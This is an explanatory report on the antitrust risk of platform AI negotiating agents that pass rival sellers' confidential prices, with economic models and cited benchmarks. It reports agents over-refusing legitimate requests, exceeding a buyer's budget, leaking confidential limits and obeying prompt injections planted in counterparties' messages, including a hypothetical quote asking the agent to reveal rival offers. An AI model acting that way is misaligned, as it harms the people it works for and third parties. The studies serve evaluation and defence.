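# When a platform's AI negotiating agent passes rivals' prices between sellers: how to judge the antitrust risk

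## What a platform's negotiating agent does and what competition law asks of it

A negotiating agent is AI software that bargains over a price on somebody's behalf, exchanging offers with the other side until there is a deal or no prospect of one. A platform negotiating agent is one that a single platform runs to bargain with, or recommend prices to, many competing sellers. Under competition law, those sellers are supposed to set their prices independently. But the agent holds figures that each seller would normally keep from the others, and it can pass on one seller's confidential discount in a message to a rival.

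Lawyers worry most about nonpublic price information, meaning a price, offer, discount or pricing plan that a rival could not see by ordinary shopping. Passing it on can raise or lower prices, and can be lawful or unlawful, depending largely on whom the agent works for.

### Buyer's agents, seller's agents and the platform's own

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act for a human principal. In a price negotiation, the principal can be the buyer, the seller or the platform between them.

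CarEdge, an American company founded in 2020 by Ray Shefska and his son Zach, sells an AI agent that negotiates for car buyers. The customer names the vehicle, and the software sets up an email address and phone number, contacts dealerships and haggles with them in writing while the customer stays anonymous. It runs on existing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with CarEdge's own price data and negotiation training added. Smith (2025), in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*, reported that the company launched the agent in July 2025 and by September had deployed it over 10,000 times and collected prices from thousands of dealerships. When one early customer wanted a Honda Accord, the dealer opened at $38,180 and the agent had the price down to $36,900 after 13 messages, according to Shefska in *AI Is Poised To Change How We Buy Cars*.

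Agents that negotiate for sellers are newer in this trade. Chris Hudson, who manages a Subaru dealership in Salt Lake City, set CarEdge's agent on his own sales staff, and they haggled with it for four hours without realising it was a machine. He then built an agent for the dealership. *First publicly known agent to agent car deal goes down* (CDG News, 2026) describes the sale that followed, in which both sides used software agents. Platforms also offer sellers more limited tools. Chain Store Age (2026) reported that sellers on Facebook Marketplace can turn on automatic replies to buyers and edit them beforehand.

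An intermediary can also use AI agents on its own behalf. The freight broker C.H. Robinson says its AI agents quote prices, among other tasks. Such a broker earns the difference between what shippers pay and what carriers accept, so its interests differ from both sides'.

An agent's incentive to pass on a price depends on its principal. A buyer's agent that quotes one seller's offer to another is usually seeking a discount. A seller's agent with the same figure may find that the seller doesn't need to offer one. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale wants many sales, but it also earns more on each one when prices are high.

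An agent also does not always do what its principal wants. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarises experiments with the models of that time, in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. In one example, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent committed to $900. Models have improved a good deal since, but an agent that can exceed a budget can also break an instruction to keep a seller's offer confidential, because the two constraints are much alike.

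### Who supplies the agent, and who keeps the offers

Shahidi and colleagues also sort agents by where they come from. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, who takes it from site to site, and each site sees only what the agent discloses. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform that hosts the deal, as rental shoes come from the bowling alley. The platform's agent requires little effort from the user and has access to data that outsiders lack. But the user cannot take it elsewhere or easily inspect it, and it may steer deals toward the platform's interests.

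Shahidi and colleagues thought platforms might eventually shut out agents they had not supplied. eBay has partly done so. Its updated terms, in force since 20 February 2026, target bots that search for items, negotiate prices and complete purchases, according to MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models*. In a statement published by CX Network, eBay said that unauthorised agents may not act on its site and that the rules protect buyers and sellers. The rules may well protect them, but a platform that excludes outside agents and offers its own can also raise that agent's adoption rate, which is the share of competing sellers in a market that use the same agent or pricing tool.

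Who supplies a negotiating agent matters to competition law mainly because the supplier can pool information from different users' negotiations. An agent that works for one user and doesn't share information with other agents sees only that user's negotiations. A platform's agent takes part in every user's negotiations and can conduct them simultaneously because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, it is limited by computing power rather than by human time and attention.

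CarEdge shows that the two categories leak. Its agent is bring-your-own from a dealer's point of view, since no dealer supplies it. Yet one company runs every copy and keeps the quotes that all of them bring back. By late October 2026 CarEdge (2026) counted about 157,000 approaches to dealers and nearly 1.5 million messages from its agent. (The company also reports about $74 million in savings, but it measures a saving as the highest quote on a car minus the final one, which is not the difference between the final price and what the buyer would have paid without the agent.)

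On its sales page, *We negotiate your next car. You pick it up*, CarEdge promises to bargain with several dealers in parallel and to work them "against each other". The page does not specify whether the agent tells one dealer another's figure. In February 2026, CarEdge began grading more than 4,600 dealerships using over 40,000 quotes from its negotiating platform (Auto Dealer Today, 2026). Under its *DTI Rating Methodology* (2026), CarEdge publishes every quote that meets its validity criteria, so rival dealers can read the quotes as well as buyers.

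A platform's agent can also pass a rival's prices to a seller more directly. CarEdge offers dealers in its certification programme five "mystery shops" a month, and the target can be a competitor. The AI asks the target dealership for its full price "the way a real buyer would", and the dealer who ordered the shop receives the conversation, the buyer's order and every fee. CarEdge's *Dealer Transparency Index Program Rules* (2026) require the company to use best efforts to remove the names, contact details and signatures of the rival's employees before delivery. They also bar anyone from using a redaction request to hide prices.

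None of this shows that any dealer has agreed on anything with another. Dealers could already send somebody to pose as a customer, and published quotes help buyers avoid hidden fees. The quotes may not even be nonpublic price information, since a rival could get any one of them by asking. But asking thousands of dealers is harder, and Shefska wrote that asking a dealer is the only real way to learn what a car will cost. So an agent that began on the buyer's side now feeds a system that carries prices between dealers. The company has also moved closer to being an intermediary between buyers and dealers in other ways. It sells dealers an AI sales agent, and CarEdge invites them into a network whose members get priority access to its buyers.

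### Three sellers of chairs

In an invented example, a platform buys office chairs for its customers every week. Its agent seeks offers from three sellers, A, B and C, who all sell identical chairs at a list price of $100. Supplying a chair costs A $70, B $80 and C $90. The agent can tell each seller what the others have offered.

Suppose B offers $92. The agent tells A about the offer and asks for a better one, and A, whose cost is well below that, lowers its price to $89. The customer pays $3 less than B offered and $11 less than the list price. Buyers have long used one seller's bid to get a lower price from another, and it is hard to see an objection on these facts.

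B, however, cut its price by $8 to win the order and lost anyway, because A heard about the cut in time to beat it. If B expects this to happen every week, it will no longer see a discount as a way to win business and may leave its price at $100. A and C can reason the same way about their own discounts. So although the message led A to lower its price this week, it also gave every seller reason to expect rivals to notice and respond to a cut.

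### Competitive price, monopoly price and tacit collusion

To tell whether an agent has raised prices, we need to know the competitive price. This is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, given one round of competition. Economists call it the Nash price. If the platform always chooses the cheapest chair, the competitive price here is about $80, with A selling just below B's cost. B cannot undercut A without making a loss. A would lose the order if it charged noticeably more, and would earn less if it cut its price. A still earns about $10 a chair, so a competitive price can be higher than the seller's cost.

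The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of all three businesses would choose to earn the most. If customers will pay at most $100 for a chair, the monopoly price is $100. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp notes that a well-functioning cartel charges the same price as a monopolist. Customers in the example could therefore lose up to about $20 a chair. Hovenkamp also notes that even a cartel with only a rough idea of that price can be profitable for its members and harmful to everybody else.

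Sellers can sometimes reach such prices without a cartel. In tacit collusion, sellers have no agreement, but prices stay above the competitive level because each seller anticipates how the others will respond. A keeps its price at $95 because it expects B and C to match any cut, and they keep theirs for the same reason. Hovenkamp quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who argued in 1941 that firms that learn from experience will sooner or later act as though they had combined. An agent that reports every offer to every seller could speed up that learning.

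### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Hovenkamp explains that all three require an agreement between two or more independent actors. The agreement need not be written or even spoken; a shared commitment to a common plan is enough, and a court may infer one from circumstances. Similar prices alone don't prove an agreement, so courts look for a plus factor, an additional fact that helps them infer one. This is why tacit collusion usually escapes Section 1, even when customers pay the same prices a cartel would have charged.

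Once there is an agreement, US courts judge it in one of two main ways. Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as price fixing, are unlawful without proof of their effects. If A, B and C promise each other to charge $100 for a chair, they cannot defend themselves by showing that $100 was a reasonable price. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an arrangement's harm to competition against its benefits. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to information exchange, in which competitors share commercial data, directly or through a third party, without agreeing on a price.

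The EU's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements between businesses, decisions by their trade associations, and concerted practices. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces independent conduct. The article prohibits all three when their object or effect is to restrict competition. A restriction "by object" is the nearest EU equivalent of a per se offence because the authority need not prove effects, although the businesses may still try to justify it by its benefits to consumers.

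A hub-and-spoke conspiracy is an agreement among competitors that they reach through a common intermediary instead of directly. As in a wheel, the intermediary is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. In the chair example, the platform is the hub and A, B and C are the spokes. Each sale is an ordinary contract between the platform and one seller. A rim would require some commitment among A, B and C about what they will charge the platform, which the three contracts do not create by themselves.

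US courts generally require that rim before they treat the arrangement as price fixing among competitors. For Hovenkamp, it is enough that each seller agrees with the hub to charge the price the hub recommends, even if the sellers have agreed on nothing with one another. He argues that using software does not change this, because the Sherman Act does not specify who must do the agreeing, though liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do. As it stands, the chair agent's conduct would not be price fixing even under his test, because the agent recommends no price and nobody has promised to follow one, so only the exchange of offers remains to be judged.

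### The order of the inquiry

An assessment has to establish the facts before applying the law, because nobody can say what the sellers agreed to without knowing what each could learn. The first step is to trace how one seller's offer can reach another seller, whether through runtime use (the agent draws on the data to produce today's offer or recommendation) or training use (the developer builds the model with the data beforehand). The second is to predict whether passing on prices will raise or lower them. The third is to look for an agreement among the sellers and, if there is no agreed price, to ask whether the exchange of information is unlawful by itself. Decided cases help with the third step, especially those on rent-pricing software, the closest thing to such an agent that courts have examined. Some of these cases ended in a consent judgment, a court order that embodies a settlement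 and binds the defendant without a finding of liability. Measurements from real markets and tests with language-model agents in simulated markets can then support or refute the prediction. It makes sense to set limits on what the agent may use and say only after that check.

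## Tracing how one seller's price can reach another through the agent

Suppose one week B quotes the platform $85 for a chair and asks it to keep the figure confidential. C has quoted $90, which is its cost. The agent then starts negotiating with A. B's price can reach A through what the agent writes, what it offers, or the data its developer used to build it. Only some of these routes show up in a log of the messages to A.

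### Routes from B to A

In the most obvious route, the agent tells one seller what a named rival has quoted. It writes to seller A, "B has offered $85. Can you beat it?" A learns who made the offer, the price and the date, and anyone who searches the message log will find the disclosure.

The agent can say "I have an offer at $85" without naming the seller. Buyers often say this, and A cannot be sure that it is true. But A has only two rivals, and if it knows that C cannot supply a chair for less than $90, then the offer, if real, must be B's. Leaving out the name protects B less when there are fewer sellers. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether language models keep to an assigned role, makes a similar distinction in its scoring guide for a financial adviser. The adviser may discuss anonymised examples, but using a client's information in a way that could identify the client is a partial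 breach, even if the client isn't named.

The agent can reveal a rival's price without mentioning another offer. It can write, "I can pay $84," where $84 is $1 below the lowest rival quote. If A works out the rule, it can add the dollar back to get that quote. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, built an agent that pools offers in this way, but that agent sells one product to three buyers. Each buyer sees only its own conversation, while the agent's working record holds every message and offer from all three. The agent can send only seven messages in total, so it has to choose which buyers to pursue. After training, it closed 99.5% of its deals with the buyer who had the highest budget, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning. It couldn't see the budgets and had to infer them from how the buyers' offers changed.

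In a transcript from Liu and colleagues, the agent opened with the same list price, $34.99, to all three buyers. The pooled offers affected which buyer it went back to, but not its opening prices. A reviewer who looks only at prices could miss this, so recording when the agent breaks off talks with A, as well as what it offers, is useful.

An agent can also bargain with several sellers without pooling their quotes. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) studies a buyer that sends agents to several sellers at once, all under one price cap that it sets before any seller gives a final answer. This week's quotes from B cannot reach A through such a cap, but last week's can if the buyer used them to set it.

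A can also learn from the agent's pattern of concessions. Suppose the agent bids $77, then $81, then $83. Each rise is half the one before, so after the third bid A can work out that the bids are heading for $85. That figure is B's quote, which is the agent's private limit in talks with A because a buyer with a firm offer at $85 has no reason to pay A more for an identical chair.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, distinguishes four kinds of leakage through behaviour:

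- Temporal leakage comes from response times, which can reveal urgency.
- Trajectory leakage comes from the shape of the path that the offers follow.
- Concession leakage comes from the size and rate of each move.
- Convergence leakage comes from the number of rounds and the way the offers settle.

Rani generated 3,000 negotiations from a formula and trained three standard machine-learning programs to guess the negotiator's private limit from the record. Their guesses were within about 5% of the range of possible limits in 82% to 83% of cases, whereas always guessing the middle succeeded in about 10%. When Rani added random noise to the offers, the programs' accuracy fell to between 32.5% and 40.2%. Rani did not measure the four kinds separately. The high accuracy is also largely a result of the formula, which raises the offer to the exact limit by the last round, and the negotiations had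 at most three rounds. A language-model agent concedes in a less regular pattern and would probably reveal less.

A also has to notice the clue. According to *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language-model bargainers that know more than the other side do not exploit that advantage to the extent game theory predicts they would. If A negotiates through such a model, the model may miss a pattern that a salesperson with a spreadsheet would catch.

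A price can also reach another seller more slowly, through memory shared between negotiations. An agent might note that "B accepts $85 if asked twice" and retrieve the note months later while bargaining with A. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that loads one user's account balance and then mentions it to another user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Mudgal and colleagues that traced such disclosures to pooled storage, where a search on behalf of one user returns another user's entries.

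Information about a seller's price can leak through the notes even if they don't contain the quote itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a laboratory assistant that saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared "playbook", which could reveal unpublished work to a colleague. An agent can also combine entries that look harmless. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems. With all six, the agent inferred facts that the user had not stated in any single session, though those facts all came from one user's own history. In the chair market, B might remark in March that freight is a tenth of its costs and complain in May that freight has reached $8 a chair. An agent that remembers both can work out that a chair costs B $80.

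All of these routes involve runtime use. Under training use, where the model has learned from past negotiations, the agent might tell A, "Most sellers of this chair settle near $86," or might hold out until A's price gets there. Nobody can point to B's quote inside the model. If the training data came from thousands of sellers, B's influence on what the model learned may be too small to matter, but with three sellers it is large. The model might also retain individual quotes, since Rani cites earlier research that extracted training data from models' outputs.

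The distinction between runtime and training use is also a weak guide to the age of the data. If a developer retrains the model every night on the day's quotes, A faces information that is only one day old, even though it came through training. A reviewer therefore needs to know when the training data end and how often the developer updates the model.

### How often agents disclose what they should keep private

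A platform can tell its agent not to reveal any seller's quote. Several research groups have tested how well language models keep information confidential when negotiating, with mixed results.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiation tasks in which three to seven agents try to agree on a plan within ten rounds. Each agent holds private facts that bear on the plan. In one set of runs, the agents had to work out which facts were sensitive, while in the other the researchers told them what to keep private and the penalty for disclosure. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and judged whether each private fact could be inferred, in part or in full.

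| Model | Private facts leaked without an instruction | Leaked despite an instruction | Leaked in full despite an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The instruction reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most leaks were hints, equivalent to telling A that it will need to go "well below $90". The tasks were deliberately difficult because the agents needed their private facts to find a good plan, and leakage tended to rise with task completion. These models are also old now.

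Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models negotiated refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated user. Depending on the model, they stated the user's limit outright in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Sixteen of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they broke it, so an agent that obeys a budget may still reveal it. In one case, the model with the best overall score told an internet provider that its client would take a $165 credit but would file a complaint without an agreement "at or above $145". The deal closed at $145.

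Liu also planted instructions in the other side's messages, such as a fake compliance check that asked for a passport number. The models followed these instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. A seller could similarly hide a request in its quote that the agent reveal all the other offers.

An agent that refused to discuss anything would keep B's quote safe but be useless for buying chairs. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) therefore counted both disclosures and unjustified refusals as failures. Nine of the 13 models they tested failed in under 20% of cases. Three failed in 54% to 75%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. Li and Shi tried better prompts and several kinds of training, but reducing one kind of failure tended to increase the other, and they concluded that the trade-off was structural.

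Later work makes the trade-off between secrecy and usefulness look less rigid. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models against an opponent that reads each reply and tries to guess the principal's secrets. The reward was the reply's usefulness minus half its leakage, the share of secrets the opponent recovered, weighted by how damaging each one is. Leakage fell from 58% to 19% for Qwen3-4B, from 37% to 6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 57% to 13% for Marin-8B, while all three became more useful. On Li and Shi's own test, the trained Qwen model made unjustified refusals in 11% of cases, down from 42%, and its leakage also fell slightly.

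Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 had a leak rate of 11% and GPT-5.5 had a rate of 19% on the test by Huang and colleagues. A prompt about loyalty made little difference. Claude's rate rose by about one percentage point and GPT-5.5's fell by three. The trained models' remaining leaks often came from overexplaining, when an agent supported a legitimate request with a fact nobody had asked for. Huang and colleagues scored single replies, but the risk of a leak grows over a negotiation. An agent with a 5% chance of revealing a quote in each reply has about a 40% chance of revealing it within ten replies, if the replies are independent.

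Most of these studies concern a principal's own secrets. Revealing a principal's budget hurts the principal, but revealing B's quote to A may save the platform money, so even a perfectly loyal agent could have a good reason to do it. Training an agent to be loyal to the platform therefore might not protect B's quote, and we cannot simply apply the leakage rates above to it.

Li and Shi's closest match to B's situation is their category on third-party confidentiality, where the agent works for someone such as a mediator or witness and must not name other people involved. They had few such cases and warn that the results are uncertain. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, did give one model confidential information from both sides. The model interviewed a buyer and a seller separately after they had struck a deal, then proposed better terms,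 which both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. But the experiment measured how satisfied people were, not whether one side's secrets reached the other.

### The replay test

A reviewer with access to the platform's system can test the agent directly by replaying a negotiation with A, changing only B's confidential quote, and measuring the change in what the agent tells or offers A. A's messages, C's quote, and the agent's instructions, memory and model version all stay the same.

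*CascadeLedger* (2026) sets out a formal version of this test for systems that combine several language models. Two runs should lead to the same action if they differ only in information that the system is not yet entitled to use. If the actions differ, the system depends on the hidden information, even if its log shows no access to it. Reading source code, as experts did in the litigation over Yardi's rent-pricing software, can show which data a program loads, but not how a language model will respond to that data.

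Language models can also give different answers to the same input. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) explains how to allow for this by measuring how much the results vary when nothing relevant has changed and counting only effects larger than that variation.

Suppose the reviewer runs the chair negotiation 50 times at each setting, with C's quote fixed at $90, and gets these invented results:

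| B's confidential quote | Average counteroffer to A |
|---|---|
| $85 | $84.10 |
| $85, repeated | $83.80 |
| $87 | $85.90 |
| $95 | $88.90 |

The average counteroffers in the two batches at $85 differ by 30 cents, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Raising B's quote by $10 raises the average counteroffer by $4.95, far more than the noise, so information about B's price is reaching A.

The agent bids about $1 below the lowest rival quote. Its counteroffer rises almost dollar for dollar as B's quote goes from $85 to $87, but once B goes above $90, C's quote is the lowest, and by the time B quotes $95 the counteroffer has leveled off near $89. The agent therefore does not pass on a fixed share, such as half, of any change in B's quote. A reviewer who had compared only $95 with $99 would have found no effect and cleared the agent, so it is important to try several values for B and to vary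 C's quote as well.

A sees individual counteroffers, not an average of 50 runs. If a single counteroffer is typically within $2 of the average, and A knows the agent's rule, then A can infer the lowest rival quote to within about $2 from one message. If B and C don't change their quotes for four weeks, A can average four counteroffers and reduce the error to about $1.

The agent can reveal B's price through its wording as well as through the prices it sends. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) counts a leak as explicit if the secret follows from the conversation, and as implicit if an adversary guesses it correctly and with high confidence. The reviewer can borrow this method by blanking out the prices in the messages to A and asking another model whether B had quoted $85 or $95. Guessing at random would get about 50 of 100 transcripts right. If the model gets 80 right, the wording carries information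 about B's price, even if no message mentions another offer.

The test can miss several kinds of influence, the most serious being that of training data. If the developer trained the model on B's past quotes, those quotes affect both runs, so comparing the runs won't reveal their influence. Detecting it would require a second model trained without B's data, which would cost much more.

The agent's memory can also spoil the comparison, so the reviewer has to change B's quote everywhere it appears, including in notes the agent derived from it. Wiping the memory before each run would remove the route the reviewer wants to examine. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* points out that benchmarks cannot detect leaks across sessions if they reset an agent's memory between tasks.

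Another difficulty is that A would answer a different counteroffer differently, so the two negotiations diverge from that point. *CascadeLedger* stops at the first difference, but stopping there would hide a pattern of concessions. The alternative is to replace A with a script that follows fixed rules. Using a scripted opponent, Liu found that adding a sentence that stated the user's limit reduced the user's gain by about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the limit and 1 is the best achievable deal.

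The test also covers only the agent, so it would not detect B's price reaching A through a dashboard, an email from the platform's staff or a service like CarEdge's mystery shops. A positive result does not establish wrongdoing, because any buyer who plays one bid against another would produce the same result.

### Sorting the information by type

Once the reviewer knows what reaches A, they need to describe it precisely. "B's price" could mean a figure on B's website or a discount that B plans to withdraw next month, and A can use them in very different ways.

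| What A learns | Public or private | Current or old | Named or aggregated | Past price or future plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B lists this chair at $100." | Public | Current | Named | Neither: today's list price |
| "B has offered $85." | Private | Current | Named | Neither: today's offer |
| "I have an offer at $85." | Private | Current | Unnamed, but easy to guess | Neither: today's offer |
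| "Most sellers settled near $86 last year." | Private | Old | Aggregated | Past price |
| "B will stop discounting in January." | Private | Current | Named | Future plan |

B's list price is public, so A learns little if the agent repeats it. A discount that B offered only to the platform is nonpublic price information, even if several people at the platform know about it.

The age of a price matters because costs and demand change, but a price doesn't become harmless after a fixed number of months. If B's costs have been stable for a year, last year's discount is still a good guide to what B will accept. In a market where sellers quote every week, last week's quote is nearly current.

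Aggregation hides B's price only if there are enough sellers. Suppose the agent tells A that this week's three quotes average $88. A knows it quoted $89, so the other two quotes must add up to $175. If A also knows that C never goes below $90, then B's quote is at most $85, and exactly $85 if C quoted $90. An average of 300 quotes would tell A almost nothing about B's price.

A can respond to one of B's past prices only after B has charged it. But if A learns in December that B will stop discounting in January, A can end its own discounts the same day B does, before either has lost an order.

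## Predicting whether passed-on prices will push prices up or down

A replay test can show that B's quote reaches A, but not whether customers will pay more or less for chairs as a result. Good arguments support both outcomes, because disclosing the quote can lower this week's price but also discourage later discounts.

### The case for lower prices

If the platform has a quote only from A, A can charge close to $100. If the agent instead approaches all three sellers and keeps showing them the best offer so far, C drops out at $90 and B at $80. A then wins the order at about the competitive price, and the customer saves up to $20.

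When the agent passes on offers in this way, it runs an open auction in which sellers bid the price down until it stops at the second-lowest cost. The platform could expect the same saving without disclosing any offers, so the saving is not a strong argument for letting the agent pass them on.

Suppose each seller instead submits one sealed offer and the platform takes the lowest. A higher offer gives A a bigger margin if it wins but makes it more likely to lose. Suppose also that A knows only that each rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100, and that its rivals reason the same way. A's best offer is then what it would expect the lower rival cost to be if both rivals' costs were above its own $70. The lower of two costs picked at random between $70 and $100 averages $80, so A offers $80, as in the open auction.

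The two prices match on average, a result economists call revenue equivalence, but they won't match every week. If B's cost were $75, the open auction would end at $75 while A's sealed offer would still be $80. EconPort's *Revenue Equivalence for One-sided Markets* gives the main assumptions, which are that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit, and that each bidder's valuation (here, the seller's cost) is private and independent of the others'. The sellers' costs must also come from the same range with the same odds.

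Under these assumptions, the expected price is $100 with one seller, about $87 with two, $80 with three and $76 with four, whether the offers are open or sealed. The saving comes from having more rivals, and disclosure by itself adds nothing to it on average.

Relaxing the assumptions can favour either format. Sellers who dislike risk cut their sealed offers further to avoid losing the order, so the buyer pays less with sealed offers. Disclosure can help the buyer when sellers are unsure about a cost they all share, such as next year's price of timber. Each seller then adds a cushion to its offer in case it wins only because it underestimated that cost. Seeing other offers helps it estimate the cost better and reduce the cushion. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) restates the classic version of this result, Milgrom and Weber's linkage principle, for a seller that auctions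 something to buyers.

Thomas and Wilson (2001), in *The Effect of Offer Verifiability*, tested disclosure in a laboratory. Student buyers negotiated by text message with two or four student sellers, whose costs were random amounts between 0 and 6 experimental dollars. Everyone could see the best standing offer. They compared the results with those of their earlier experiment, in which sellers could not verify what the buyer said rivals had offered.

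With four sellers, showing the best offer raised the average price by a third, from about 1.87 to 2.49. With two sellers, it made no significant difference. Thomas and Wilson suggest that a seller facing three rivals whose offers are hidden bids aggressively because it doesn't know how low they have gone, while a seller that can see the best offer has less reason to. Visible offers also stop the buyer from bluffing. In one transcript, a buyer told a seller that the best offer was 0.80, and the seller replied that the screen showed 0.90.

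The number of sellers mattered more than disclosure. With visible offers, the average price was 3.46 with two sellers and 2.50 with four. The earlier experiment, *A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations*, found that negotiating with two sellers led to higher prices than a sealed auction, and that with four sellers the prices were indistinguishable. The experiments used small groups of students, and each buyer kept the same sellers throughout, so they are not a pure test of one-off bargaining. But they do not support the idea that a buyer gains by showing sellers one another's offers.

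Disclosure can also prevent deals between AI agents. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only how the others' costs and valuations ranked, but 64% when they knew the exact figures, because they demanded too much.

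### Why secret discounts undo collusion

The argument for higher prices depends on what sellers expect to happen after this week's order. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that sellers would like to collude and asked what prevents them. A seller that secretly undercuts the agreed price earns more than one that keeps to it, so collusion lasts only if the others can detect a cut. Once they detect it, they can match it, and the cut no longer wins any business. If sellers detect cuts slowly or rarely, they can hold the price only a little above the competitive level, where cheating gains little. Stigler was writing about agreements, but the same reasoning applies to tacit collusion.

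If nobody tells a seller its rivals' prices, it has to infer a rival's discount from its own lost sales. One bad week may be due to chance, and the seller doesn't want to start a price war by mistake. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) explains that the seller therefore has to wait until its average sales over many weeks are lower than chance would explain, and that the wait is longer if its sales normally vary a lot.

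Suppose A sells about 100 chairs a week across all its customers, typically give or take 20, and a secret discount by B takes 10 sales a week from it. A can't distinguish a shortfall of 10 in one week from normal variation. The typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks, so A needs 16 weeks of sales to bring it down to 5 chairs, half the size of the shortfall. If the agent writes "B has offered $85", A learns of the discount the same day.

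Stigler also explained why secret discounts tend to go to large customers. If there is a 1% chance that a rival hears about any one discount, a seller that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance that a rival hears about at least one. With 1,000 customers it is almost certain. Selling the same volume to one large buyer takes only one secret deal, so the chance stays at 1%. A platform that buys chairs every week for thousands of customers is a large buyer, so we should expect its confidential quotes to include the discounts that break collusion. An agent that passes those quotes to rival sellers removes secrecy where it is most useful for undermining collusion.

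Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against buyers who report fully and correctly what sellers have offered them. His example was a government that opens sealed bids in public and identifies every bidder. Private buyers are less reliable informants. They often invent offers to test a seller, and if sellers withdraw a low offer each time a buyer reveals it, the buyer learns to keep quiet. A platform could also learn to keep offers quiet, but only by following its prices for months. If it judges the agent by the discount it wins from each seller's first quote, disclosure will look like a success.

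### How long a delay collusion can survive

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, worked out how quickly rivals must learn of a price cut for collusion to last. Let k be a seller's profit per period while everyone colludes, u its profit while it undercuts unnoticed, and c its profit at the competitive price. A seller earns the most per period while undercutting and the least at the competitive price, so u > k > c. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's.

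A seller that keeps colluding earns k in every period. Adding up k + δk + δ²k and so on gives a total of

k / (1 − δ)

If rivals learn of a cut after L periods, a seller that undercuts earns u for L periods and c in every period after that. Its total is

[u(1 − δ^L) + cδ^L] / (1 − δ)

Collusion holds if the total from colluding is at least as large. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

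δ^L ≥ (u − k) / (u − c)

The right-hand side compares the extra profit from undercutting with what the seller loses once its rivals respond. The left-hand side shrinks as the delay grows, which makes collusion harder to sustain.

For some numbers, take the four-seller simulated market of Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, in which a seller earns 0.34 by undercutting, 0.20 at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price. The threshold is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or 0.54. If δ is 0.9, a seller that colludes forever gets a total of 2.00, and a seller that undercuts gets the following:

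| Periods before rivals respond | δ^L | Total from undercutting | Does collusion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.06 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 2.02 | No |
| 12 | 0.28 | 2.67 | No |

Sellers can sustain collusion with a delay of five periods but not six. The 0.34 is for one particular price cut. The most profitable cut would earn about 0.355 and raise the threshold to 0.56, which doesn't change the result. If an agent reduced the delay from six periods to one, undercutting would go from being slightly profitable to costing the seller almost half its total profit.

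The result depends heavily on the discount factor δ. If δ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, collusion would survive a delay of 61 periods. If a period is a week, interest rates alone would put δ above 0.99, though a seller will also discount next week's profit if it might lose the contract or stop making the chair. We should therefore trust the formula for the direction of the effect but be wary of any exact number of weeks.

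It also assumes that the sellers are identical, that they expect to keep competing indefinitely, and that after a single price cut they all charge the competitive price forever. A, B and C are not identical. If they all charged $100 and split the orders equally, A would make $30 on a third of the chairs, an average of $10 per chair ordered. A already makes that much by winning every order at $80. It would have no reason to collude unless it got more than a third of the orders, and sellers who cannot talk to each other may struggle to settle on an unequal split.

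Even when the condition holds, it shows only that collusion could last. Overgaard and Møllgaard stress that patient sellers could settle on many different prices, including the competitive one, and need some shared understanding of which to aim for. Past prices help sellers check whether a rival has cheated, while news of future prices helps them agree on what to charge. So an agent that passes on sellers' planned prices can help them start colluding as well as keep colluding.

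Overgaard and Møllgaard also considered rivals who detect a cut at once or not at all. If q is the chance of detection in each period, collusion holds when

δ ≥ (u − k) / [(u − k) + q(k − c)]

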